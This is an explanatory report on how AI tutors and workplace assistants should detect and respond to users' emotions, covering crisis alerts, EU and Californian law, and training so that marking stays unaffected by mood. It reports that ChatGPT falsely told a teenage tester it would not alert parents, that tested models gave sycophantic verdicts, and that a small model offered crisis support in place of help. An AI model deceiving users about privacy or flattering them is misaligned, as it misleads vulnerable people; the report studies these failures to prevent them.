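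A second check before anyone else is told can raise the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a trained reviewer recognises 90% of the real crises among the 118 alerts and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. About 16 real cases and 10 false ones would remain, so 62% of those alerts would be correct. The reviewer would also wrongly dismiss about two students in crisis, who should still get the offer of help in the chat.

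The assistant can often check first by asking the user what they meant. The pupil's "I'm just stupid" doesn't suggest a crisis, and a helpline number would probably make the pupil feel worse. The employee's "I can't take much more" is more ambiguous. The assistant could ask, "Do you mean the deadline, or are you thinking about hurting yourself?" and offer to finish the summary either way. It should keep helping with the task to avoid the failure of the small Llama model, which answered emotional medical questions with crisis support alone.

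A tutor can take a pupil's word that they aren't bored, but it should be more careful when someone takes back a statement about danger. A Common Sense Media tester described symptoms of psychosis to ChatGPT, then wrote that it was all a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT suggested speaking to an adult but agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory. A frightened teenager might write the same thing as one who was joking, so the assistant should at least ask again whether the user is safe.

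### Telling a school or an employer

A school has a duty of care to pupils who are minors, and may have a counsellor who can speak to a pupil the same day. If an alert goes only to that counsellor and leads to a private conversation, it may be justified even at 15%. The same alert is much harder to defend if it also goes to a police officer or into a disciplinary file. Schools that can't afford counsellors have a weaker case for alerts because they are less able to help the pupils they identify.

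Parents usually need to know about a serious risk, but sometimes a parent is the danger. In the Common Sense Media test, a tester posing as a teenager with an abusive father wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A counsellor could ask about a teenager's home life before calling her parents, whereas an automatic email would go to the father without that check.

An employer may also want to help, but it decides who gets promoted or dismissed, and its employees are adults who can choose whom to tell. If the same detector monitored 10,000 employees, it would flag 118 of them to the employer as possibly suicidal. About 100 of them would not be suicidal, and some might never learn why their manager had stopped giving them important work. The other 18 or so could lose their jobs when they were least able to cope with it.

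A workplace assistant should offer a distressed employee a helpline, any confidential counselling the company provides, and help with writing to someone they trust. It shouldn't notify a manager or human resources unless the employee asks it to. If trained reviewers believe that someone's life is in immediate danger, it is better to alert emergency services than the employer. The hardest cases involve jobs such as flying a plane, where a crisis could endanger others. Even then, an occupational health doctor could restrict the person's duties without telling the manager why.

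OpenAI's Trusted Contact would suit workplaces better than alerts to the employer, because the user chooses in advance who is alerted. However, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the feature is unavailable in Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces. An employee or university student therefore can't use it on an organisation's account, even though the administrator may be able to read the chat.

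An assistant can also mislead users about who may learn what they tell it. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT told a 16-year-old tester it wouldn't contact parents, although parental alerts were on. A false promise of secrecy could lead a teenager to reveal something that would put them in danger if a violent parent learned of it. It could also leave a teenager feeling betrayed by the only thing they had confided in. If a deployer can read the conversation, the assistant should say so when it offers a helpline, so that the person can choose to continue by phone.

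### Laws that require a response

California's SB 243 was enacted in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, an operator can't let a companion chatbot engage with users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details.

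California's companion chatbot law effectively requires the chatbot to detect distress, but only distress that the user expresses. It doesn't require the operator to tell a parent, school or employer. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that operators must also send the state annual reports that contain no personal information, and that people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The reports include the number of crisis referrals, but this doesn't show how many people needed a referral or how many crises the chatbot missed.

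Most workplace assistants probably fall outside SB 243, which exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or productivity. It is less clear whether the law covers tutors. A California Legislature analysis contrasts companion products such as Replika with general-use models such as ChatGPT, but the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the law may also reach some chatbots that weren't designed purely for social interaction. A tutor that only marks algebra is unlikely to qualify as a companion, but one that has a name and a personality and remembers a child's worries from week to week is much closer to qualifying.

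China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). They cover systems that simulate human personality traits in continuous emotional interactions (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). They ban content that encourages suicide or self-harm, or that creates emotional dependency that could distort real relationships. Just Security contrasts this attempt to regulate attachment with US state laws, which focus on children and suicide prevention.

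The final Chinese rules exclude customer-service bots and productivity tools, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, so they should not apply to an ordinary workplace assistant. Whether they apply to a tutor again depends on whether it offers a continuing emotional relationship as well as lessons. A school or employer whose assistant falls outside both laws can still require, in its contract with the developer, a crisis protocol that lists who may receive an alert.

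## What European and Californian law allows

The European Union's AI Act prohibits emotion inference in schools and workplaces only if it relies on biometric data, at least as the European Commission interprets it. A French school that gives pupils a tutor that listens for frustration in their voices is therefore probably breaking the law. California's new ban, AB 1883, covers inferences from any kind of evidence but protects only employees, so a Californian school could use the same tutor on its pupils without violating it. A dashboard that shows managers their employees' moods, inferred from chat messages, would probably violate the Californian ban but not the European one.

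### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation in *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. These guidelines are not binding. The Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

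**Inferring an emotion.** Software may register a smile, a frown or a raised voice, but it must not infer from these how the person feels. The European Commission would let a broadcaster count how often its presenters smile at the camera, but would not let a supermarket use cameras to track whether its staff are happy. This distinction may give staff little protection, because a manager who receives a count of smiles can still infer how they feel.

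The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, and developers can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The Commission's examples include employees' boredom and students' interest and attention, so the ban probably covers most of the states that classroom software is built to detect. Software like Kaiser's, which scored nurses' tone of voice for empathy, would probably be illegal in Europe too. It is less clear whether the ban covers confidence, which UNC-ITSPOKE estimated from students' voices, but a regulator that counts attention as an emotion might count confidence too.

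Some other limits are unclear. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, raises the question of whether the ban covers moods, or products that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. The second issue matters for general voice models that can also respond to tone. The Forum also doubts that the ban covers inferring intentions, such as predicting from an employee's face that they will resign. The Dutch data protection authority thinks it does, and the Commission's wording suggests the same.

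The European Commission reads the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions as applying only to inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, posture, heartbeats and typing rhythm. Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the requirement from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", so that the ban has a similar scope to the other rules on such systems. The ban therefore covers an assistant that infers frustration from how someone types, but not one that infers it from what they wrote.

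The Commission's list of systems excluded from the ban covers all emotion inference that doesn't use biometric data, although its example of permitted text analysis, software that determines the style or tone of an article, is quite different from reading a pupil's message. A tutoring assistant may therefore infer discouragement from the words "I'm just stupid", but not from how hesitantly the pupil typed them. MathBuddy could keep its text classifier in a European school but would have to switch off its webcam.

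The guidelines don't settle whether click logs count as biometric data. Wrong answers and hint requests record what a pupil did with the task, so they are probably not biometric. Response times are closer to typing rhythm. The ASSISTments detectors used all three. A voice tutor that transcribes speech, discards the sound and analyses only the words probably also falls outside the ban, but the Commission doesn't discuss that design.

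The definition of biometric data is also disputed. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data counts as biometric only if it allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, and the Commission relies on that omission. But the Future of Privacy Forum points to a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, under which the term should be read in light of the GDPR. If a court read it that way, the ban would not cover many systems that read emotion from a face or voice but cannot identify anyone.

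The European Commission interprets the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions as covering home offices, temporary sites, volunteers and job applicants. The Commission also includes schools and training institutions of every level, public or private, online or in person. An adult may use a language app that recognises emotions at home, but a college may not require its students to use the same app. An exam system may track students' eyes to detect cheating, unless it also tries to detect anxiety. A call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger, but not its employees'.

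The guidelines make an exception for training, which is close to the middle position of responding to emotion without reporting it. A call centre may use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if human resources never sees the results and they can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion. A college may use it in role-play for trainee actors or teachers if the results can't influence their marks. The Commission doesn't extend the exception to ordinary lessons, and Article 5(1)(f) itself doesn't contain it, so a developer of private voice tutors shouldn't rely on it.

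The Commission interprets the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. Medical treatment has to involve an approved medical device, and safety covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. Employers can't use the exception to monitor general well-being, burnout or depression. They also can't use a digital assistant to measure anxiety or boredom unless a lapse would be dangerous, such as when someone is operating heavy machinery. Even then, they can't reuse the data to assess the person's work.

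An employer or school must also have an explicit need for the system, and the Commission expects it to check whether a less intrusive method would work. A school that wanted to detect suicidal pupils from their voices could argue that this protects life, but it would have to explain why responding to what pupils write isn't enough.

The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, so detecting it doesn't need an exception. An employer can use a camera to warn a driver who is falling asleep. The ban would apply if the camera also reported that the driver was bored, unless the boredom posed a specific danger.

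### Rules for systems outside the ban

Biometric emotion recognition is still "high-risk" under the AI Act when the ban doesn't apply, for example in a language app that people buy for themselves or a system that qualifies for the safety exception. The duties for high-risk systems include oversight by people with the training and authority to stop the system.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists emotion recognition among the systems affected.

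The amendment left the ban on emotion inference in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, confirms that no rule already in force was rolled back. The EU added two prohibitions, on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and on material depicting child sexual abuse. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

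Since 2 August 2026, anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, at the latest when they first encounter it, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. In July, the Commission approved the content of its guidance on this transparency duty, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It said the guidance would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, but the duty applies regardless.

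According to Paul, Weiss, draft EU guidance would also apply the duties for high-risk systems to developers of general-purpose models, unless their documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. A company that advertises its voice model's sensitivity to emotion might struggle to argue that it had excluded emotion recognition.

Inferring emotions from text does not by itself bring an assistant under these rules, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data. The assistant may still be high-risk under the Act's separate category for AI used to manage workers, which could include a dashboard that managers use to assess staff. The Act's prohibitions on harmful manipulation and exploitation also apply, whether or not the assistant uses biometric data.

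Data protection law can also restrict emotion inference. In 2022 the Hungarian authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices, and ordered it to stop. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data without explicitly classifying it as biometric. The authority relied partly on employees' subordinate position, so a regulator could probably apply the same reasoning to an employer that analysed workplace messages for emotion.

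The Act lets EU countries keep or pass laws that protect workers better than it does, and unions can negotiate stricter terms. A country could therefore forbid employers from inferring workers' emotions from text without waiting for the EU to change the Act. The provision the European Commission cites covers only workers, so a country couldn't rely on it to protect pupils in the same way.

### California's AB 1883

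Under California's AB 1883, employers may not use an AI "workplace surveillance tool" on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". They also may not use such a tool to collect neural data, which comes from measuring activity in the nervous system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, which adds sections 1580 to 1583 to the state's Labor Code, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026).

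AB 1883's definition of a surveillance tool includes any system that collects employees' data, activities, communications or behaviour, other than by a person observing them directly. The data doesn't have to be biometric, so the definition covers software that searches workplace messages for signs of frustration. The law doesn't stop a manager from reading the same messages and concluding that someone is unhappy, because the manager isn't using AI.

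A workplace chatbot also collects communications, so it probably counts as a surveillance tool even if nobody uses it to watch staff. It is less clear whether an employer uses it "for" inferring emotions when the chatbot shortens an answer because an employee seems stressed. The employer can argue that it uses the chatbot for drafting documents, but the law prohibits the inference itself, even if the employer never receives or records it.

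California Employment Law Report's *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk* (2026) describes the banned tools as ones that "claim to recognize" emotions. That description would exclude an ordinary chatbot, but the law doesn't mention product claims. A court would probably hesitate to adopt the broadest reading of the law, because every capable language model detects some emotion in text and that reading would ban nearly all of them at work. An employer that deliberately switches on an emotion feature would have a weaker defence.

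The Californian law also covers public employers, including school districts, community colleges and the state's universities. It protects only their employees, so a teacher or a student with a campus job is protected at work, but a pupil using a tutoring assistant is not. Job applicants also appear to be unprotected, because the law defines an employee as someone an employer employs. The European ban covers both pupils and applicants.

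California's wording is less clear about customers. The tool must be used "on employees", but the emotional state can be "an individual's". Call-centre software that analyses a conversation between a nurse and an angry patient might therefore be covered even if it scores only the patient. The European Commission explicitly allows employers to use such software.

### The safety clause

The safety clause in AB 1883 can be read in two ways. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. On a broad reading, safety is a complete defence, so a factory could use AI to detect anger near dangerous machinery. On a narrow reading, even a safety tool must fall outside the ban, so the factory could use only tools that don't infer emotions.

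Commentators disagree. Barnes & Thornburg, writing before Newsom signed the bill, takes the narrow view. *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) says that employers can still use AI surveillance for safety, and HR Dive also reported that the law would permit this use.

The bill's history doesn't settle the question. An early version allowed safety tools only if their AI didn't infer emotional states, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The summary of a later version included an outright exemption for tools used to ensure safety, but lawmakers then removed that wording from the summary. They may have decided against a general exemption or thought the new clause already provided one.

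There is a reasonable argument for each reading. The narrow one would make the mention of safety almost pointless, since the law never prohibited tools that neither infer emotions nor collect neural data. The broad one would let an employer describe almost any mood monitoring as violence prevention. Until a court decides, an employer would be wise to use a tool that detects direct signs of danger, such as a scream or a car leaving its lane.

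The law also has a narrower exemption for some aircraft, defence, space and national security work, but only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with federal law or a binding federal contract.

Newsom issued a signing message with the bill, according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Governors use these messages to explain their intent or ask for follow-up legislation, but the messages are not binding (Micheli, *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages*, 2025). Newsom's message therefore can't settle what the safety clause means.

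### Penalties

An employer that violates AB 1883 may have to pay up to $500 per violation, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. Barnes & Thornburg suggests that officials might count them per employee, per use or per incident. An employer that ran a mood detector on 200 employees every day for 250 working days could owe up to $100,000 if each employee counted once, or up to $25 million if each daily use on each employee counted.

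California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Courts can order an employer to stop, and to pay punitive damages and legal fees. Lawmakers removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, but the final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, without making clear how. Employees will probably depend on officials to act, and few will know that an assistant has inferred their mood.

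The final law is also much narrower than an earlier version of the bill. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) describes a May version that would also have prohibited inferences from a worker's gait and about legally protected activity, which could include joining a union. However, on the same day, Newsom signed another bill that prevents employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. That would limit how an employer could use an illegally obtained mood score.

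### Five designs under both laws

The table covers only how the EU's ban and AB 1883 apply to assistants supplied by a school or employer, except where it lists another rule.

| Design | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| A text tutor softens its tone when a pupil sounds discouraged | Allowed if it uses only the words. Using typing rhythm would bring it under the ban. | Allowed, because AB 1883 doesn't protect pupils. |
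| A voice tutor labels pupils as frustrated | Prohibited, even if nobody else sees the label. **Some uncertainty:** a court could adopt the GDPR's definition of biometric data. | Allowed for pupils, but prohibited if a school uses it on its staff. |
| A workplace chatbot adapts to emotion within the chat | Allowed if it uses only text. | **Uncertain.** It probably counts as a surveillance tool, but the employer may not be using it "for" inferring emotions. |
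| The same chatbot gives managers a mood dashboard | Outside the ban if it uses only text. Data protection law applies, and high-risk duties may follow in December 2027. | Prohibited from January 2027. **Uncertain** if managers see only team averages. |
| An alarm detects fatigue in people operating machines | Allowed, because fatigue is a physical state. | **Uncertain, but probably allowed.** The law doesn't define "emotional state", and the safety clause may help. |

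The legality of the dashboard of team averages is uncertain because the software would normally have to score each person's messages before averaging them. AB 1883 prohibits inferring an individual's emotional state, so hiding the individual scores from managers may not be enough. An employer could argue that software which scores only a whole channel does not infer any individual's emotional state.

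*California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), an October summary by the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, says the law targets technology that measures whether employees are concentrating, tired or stressed. If that is right, the fatigue alarm may be legal only under the safety clause. But people don't ordinarily call tiredness an emotion, so the alarm would probably be legal without the clause. A headband that measures brain activity collects neural data, so the employer could use it only if the broad reading of the safety clause is correct.

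### Whether the European ban should cover text

As the table shows, European law oddly prohibits a voice tutor that infers a pupil's frustration without reporting it to anyone, while a text dashboard that reports an employee's frustration to a manager is outside the ban. The exclusion of text mattered less when sentiment analysis mostly sorted messages into positive and negative, but language models can now infer much more from the same messages.

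The best argument for excluding text from the ban is that language models infer emotion whenever they process text. Banning all such inference might outlaw every capable assistant in schools and workplaces, or leave regulators to judge whether a kind reply was evidence of a violation. A tutoring assistant might also have to ignore "I want to die" unless the narrow medical and safety exception applied, although other laws require some chatbots to respond to such messages.

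People also have more control over their words than over their faces or voices, which supports treating cameras and microphones more strictly than text. This argument is weaker when software combines hundreds of polite messages to estimate whether an employee is close to burnout, because the employee never chose to reveal that.

Most of the reasons the EU gives for the ban apply to text too. The Act's introduction cites unreliable inferences, cultural differences, and the weak position of workers and students. Language models also misread emotions in messages, and a manager has the same power over an employee whether a mood score comes from a webcam or from email.

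Text may even be the greater risk at work, because employers already hold years of messages and can analyse them without installing a camera that staff would notice. A company could use an emotion detector when choosing whom to lay off even if the detector were wrong about some employees.

The exclusion also weakens the European Commission's strict approach to well-being. The Commission won't let an employer use biometric data to detect burnout, even to help the people affected, but an employer that looks for burnout in staff emails is outside the ban. Data protection law may still stop this, but a regulator would have to weigh the employer's interests against the employee's in each case.

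Extending the ban to all text would be a mistake, because it would prevent assistants from responding to feelings that users have chosen to express. The EU could prohibit schools and employers from recording emotions inferred from text, reporting them or using them in decisions, without restricting how the assistant replies. The Commission's exception for personal training similarly depends on who sees the results and what they can affect. California could adopt the same distinction, which would remove the doubt about ordinary chatbots, and could also extend its protection to pupils.

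A rule on inferring emotion from text would be harder to enforce than a ban on cameras. An inspector can see a webcam, but would need access to a company's software and records to find out whether the company analyses messages for emotion. AB 1883 already covers text, however, so it will create much the same problem in January.

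## How to specify and train acceptable responses to emotion

European and Californian law mostly restricts who may infer an emotion and from what evidence. A developer still has to decide how a text tutor should answer when it has lawfully read a discouraged pupil's message. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published rules that cover part of this decision.

### What developers already publish

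OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI released the current version on 29 October 2026 with the post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec now starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules and admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

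Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model's style should now adapt to people's preferences. Users and developers can also ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that they want this only from what it thinks they want to hear. Similarly, a tutor may adapt its tone to a pupil's mood, but it shouldn't let that mood affect its marking.

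*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI's example is a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but the user decides whether to send the email. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed material on kindness and loving humanity as if it were only a matter of style.

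OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 change under which the model should acknowledge a distressed or deluded user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. Another section added that month discourages language that could make people emotionally reliant on the assistant. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should encourage involving trusted adults when it sees a credible risk.

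Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that the company uses in training its Claude models. It sets a stricter standard of honesty for Claude than most people apply to themselves and rules out even white lies, so Claude could not tell a pupil "You basically had it!" to spare their feelings. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider users' long-term wellbeing and avoid flattery.

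Google has five teaching principles for LearnLM, its family of models tuned for education: encourage active learning, manage cognitive load, adapt to the learner, stimulate curiosity, and deepen metacognition. These principles are good reasons for a tutor to offer a hint instead of an answer, but they don't cover whether it should give a bigger hint when a pupil is frustrated.

The main gap in all three is inferred emotion. OpenAI's new guidance on context probably comes closest to filling it. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use a person's history to adjust its replies, but should not overgeneralise from it, override the details of a request or reveal private information. That would discourage a tutor from treating one bad afternoon as a personality trait. It doesn't clearly settle whether the tutor may infer boredom from a pause, or save that inference.

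### Whose instructions count

The interests of schools and employers are another weak point. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override "root" rules, and only OpenAI can set "system" rules. The application developer's instructions come next and outrank the user's. "Guidelines" come last, and context alone can override them. Mowshowitz reports that this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version.

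OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive in an open market. That is a reasonable argument for consumer apps, but pupils can't replace the tutor their school bought with a competing one.

The 2025 version also commits ChatGPT's consumer products to being open about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. OpenAI encourages administrators of organisations' accounts to follow the same principle but doesn't require it, and notes that users can always turn to the consumer product. That option is of little use to an employee whose company allows only its own assistant. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits OpenAI to optimising for users' benefit instead of revenue or unhelpful time on site. This limits OpenAI's commercial interests, but not those of an employer who wants staff to stay late.

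Anthropic's constitution lets businesses restrict and adjust Claude, but not turn it against the basic interests of its users, for example by having it manipulate them psychologically. This rule clearly forbids an instruction to exploit an employee's guilt, but it might allow an instruction to "keep people motivated until the work is finished", which could have a similar effect on someone who ought to ask for an extension.

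### An illustrative specification

The table below is an example, not any developer's policy. It applies to an assistant that responds only to feelings the user has expressed in text and does not store or report them.

| | What may change | What may not change | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Tone, pace, length and the order of points. The assistant may offer a break or another method. | Whether an answer is correct, grades, facts and warnings about risks. | How much of the answer to reveal. |
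| Distress | All of the above. The assistant may also pause the task, ask about safety and give a helpline. | The same outputs, except that the assistant may add warnings. | How soon to return to the task. |
| Confidence | How much explanation follows the verdict, and whether the tutor asks for the pupil's reasoning. | The verdict and the grade. A hesitant right answer earns full marks. | Whether to explain more to an unsure pupil, or have the pupil explain. |

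A developer also has to specify who can change each rule, and OpenAI's ranking is a useful model. Tone could be a guideline, so that a pupil who likes blunt feedback can have it. Breaks could be a setting that the user controls. Neither the user nor the deployer should be able to make the protected outputs depend on mood. A school can still decide how many marks to deduct for a slip, as long as it deducts the same number from a cheerful pupil and a miserable one. The deployer could tighten the rules, for example by telling the assistant never to comment on feelings, but it could not direct the assistant to use a user's feelings for the deployer's own purposes.

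Teaching research supports both sides of the dispute about how much to reveal. In the studies that Vanacore and colleagues review, expert tutors often give indirect cues that let students correct their own mistakes, and this tends to teach more than other kinds of feedback. When a student reaches an impasse, these tutors become more direct and take over the parts the student can't do yet, perhaps with a worked example. So a stuck student should get more help, but the research doesn't establish that a student who feels stuck should get more help than their work suggests they need.

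A tutoring assistant could base the size of a hint only on the pupil's attempts, but even a well-chosen hint is useless if the pupil has already given up. It may be better for the assistant to offer a bigger hint when the pupil seems frustrated, and let the pupil refuse it. A workplace assistant should usually give employees the full answer, unless they are using it to learn a skill.

### The invariance rule

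The column of things that may not change can be written as a formal rule. Let x be the task, including the user's work and every fact that bears on it. Let e be the emotional message, and let V(x, e) be the protected output in the assistant's reply. The rule is:

V(x, e) = V(x, neutral)

In the bracket problem, x is the equation 2(x + 3) = 16 with the pupil's three lines of working, and V is the verdict that the pupil's answer, 6.5, is wrong because of a slip in the first line. V must be the same whether the pupil adds "I'm just stupid", "too easy!" or nothing at all.

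A tutor that marks every answer correct would also satisfy this rule, so the specification must also require that V(x, neutral) is correct. Language models vary their replies at random, so they may give different verdicts on the same message. The rule should therefore apply to the probability of each verdict. If the tutor catches the slip 98% of the time for a calm pupil, it should catch it just as often for an upset one.

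Warnings need a weaker version, because the assistant may have good reason to add one for a distressed user. If W is the set of warnings in a reply, the requirement is:

W(x, neutral) ⊆ W(x, e)

The symbol ⊆ means that every warning in the neutral reply also appears in the emotional one. An assistant could add a helpline for a desperate user, but could not leave out a warning about mixing two medicines because the user sounded anxious.

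### When the rule should not hold

In the earlier example, the employee's message about the sales table, "no, STILL wrong", contains information about the task as well as irritation, and that information belongs in x. The neutral message to compare it with is therefore "The table is still wrong", and either message should make the assistant check the table again. An assistant that applied the rule mechanically would instead defend its table exactly as it would to a silent user.

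Sometimes the irritation is the only clue, as when someone replies "oh, brilliant" to a table with a missing region. No neutral message carries the same information, so here the emotion has to affect the assistant's behaviour. It can do so safely if it affects only whether the assistant checks its work. The result should match what a calm request for a check would have produced:

V(x, e) = V(x, "please check this again")

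If the table turns out to be right, the assistant should explain why, however annoyed the employee is. Without this requirement, a developer could excuse the assistant every time it gives in to an angry user by claiming it was responding to evidence.

The rule also doesn't apply when the feeling is the subject of the question. An employee who asks "Am I too angry to send this?" needs an answer that depends on how angry they are. Their anger still shouldn't change how the assistant judges the email's factual claims. Similarly, if a teacher asks pupils to rate their certainty and marks them on the accuracy of those ratings, confidence is part of the work being marked.

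Asking a tutor to delay its marking is different from asking it to falsify the marks. A pupil who writes "don't mark anything until I've done all ten" is choosing the order of the lesson, which the specification lets users do. The tutor must still mark all ten honestly afterwards.

### The rule applied to the two messages

A pupil who writes "I've tried this five times, I'm just stupid" is reporting both a fact and a feeling. The five attempts belong in x because they are evidence of how much help the pupil needs, so a neutral version of the message would keep them, as in "This is my fifth attempt." The tutor should tell both the discouraged pupil and one who sends the neutral version that 6.5 is wrong and that the slip is in the first line, and it can give both a smaller step to try next. Only the discouraged pupil needs to hear that lots of people make this slip. If the tutor gave only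 that pupil the corrected line, it would be taking a side in the dispute about how much to reveal, so it should offer the line before giving it.

"This is due at five and I can't take much more" divides in the same way. The deadline is a fact about the task, and would justify a shorter reply even if the employee were perfectly calm. Suppose the assistant has found three problems in the employee's sales report: the total on the first page should be £84,000 instead of £48,000, a claim about growth has no source, and several sentences are clumsy. It might reply:

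"The total on page one needs to change to £84,000 before five. The growth claim also needs a source, or you could cut it. The rest is wording and can wait. When you say you can't take much more, do you mean the deadline, or are you thinking about hurting yourself?"

The assistant has reordered its findings and postponed the least important ones. It still reports the missing source, even though leaving that out would have relieved the employee.

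### Writing the rule into instructions

The easiest way to get this behaviour is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's messages. A tutor's prompt might read: "Decide whether the answer is right before you consider the pupil's mood. State the verdict plainly. Then adjust your tone and pace." OpenAI ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, so a pupil who begs the tutor not to call an answer wrong can't override this prompt.

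Some evidence suggests that careful prompts help. Vanacore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a tutor with a detailed, content-rich prompt improved performance and engagement in a Harvard physics course, but the trial tested the whole tutor, not its handling of emotion. Pulipaka and colleagues' balanced instructions are more relevant, but even with those instructions Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in about a quarter of the test conversations, which is a high rate for a tutor.

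Prompts must also tell the model how to respond to an emotion, since an emotion label alone made a small model's replies worse in Kar and colleagues' tests. Another weakness of prompts is that whoever controls them can delete the rule, so a software update in January may remove a rule that pupils were promised in September.

A developer can make the rule harder to break by splitting the work into two steps. In the first, the model receives only the problem and the pupil's working, and returns a verdict. In the second, it receives the verdict and the pupil's full message, and writes the reply. The pupil's mood can't influence the verdict because the model doesn't see the full message until the second step. Affective AutoTutor had a similar separation. The reply can still blur the verdict with vague wording, and the first step will miss any information about the task that the pupil includes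 in a complaint.

### Training on matched examples

Developers can also train the model to follow the rule with matched examples. They take a piece of work with a known verdict, write several messages to go with it (neutral, discouraged, angry, boastful), and write a reply to each. The replies differ in tone but give the same verdict. Each emotion should appear equally often with right and wrong answers. Otherwise the model could learn that sad pupils are usually wrong and judge their work accordingly.

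Chua, Rees and colleagues tested a similar method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They added misleading cues to questions, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as it had without the cue. Training on one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86% on new tasks, but reduced biased reasoning from kinds of cue not in the training by only 37% on average. A developer who wants a tutor to resist tearful pleas should therefore include them in the training data, rather than rely on examples of calm users suggesting wrong answers.

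If a tutor is always trained to give the reply it would give to a neutral version of the message, it learns to ignore the pupil's feelings and becomes cold. Only its verdict on the pupil's work should stay the same. This training also preserves existing mistakes, because a model that marks a calm pupil's work wrongly will learn to mark an upset pupil's work wrongly too.

Somebody therefore has to check the target replies, and Vanacore and colleagues' review suggests how much checking they may need. In one study, experts discarded between 25% and 47% of GPT-3.5's hints, depending on the topic. In another, GPT-4 reviewed its own hints and identified 14% as inaccurate or unsuitable for the pupils' age, and human reviewers found no further errors. Newer models should make fewer mistakes. But checking the maths may not catch evasive replies, such as "You're so close, let's look at it together"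 when the pupil's answer isn't close.

Too much training against agreement may produce needless disagreement. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that recent models quibble with true claims and wonders whether training against sycophancy is the cause. This is one user's impression, but the risk is plausible. A tutor that finds fault with everything would confirm anxious pupils' doubts, which is another reason to include their right answers in the examples.

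### Scoring accuracy and tone separately

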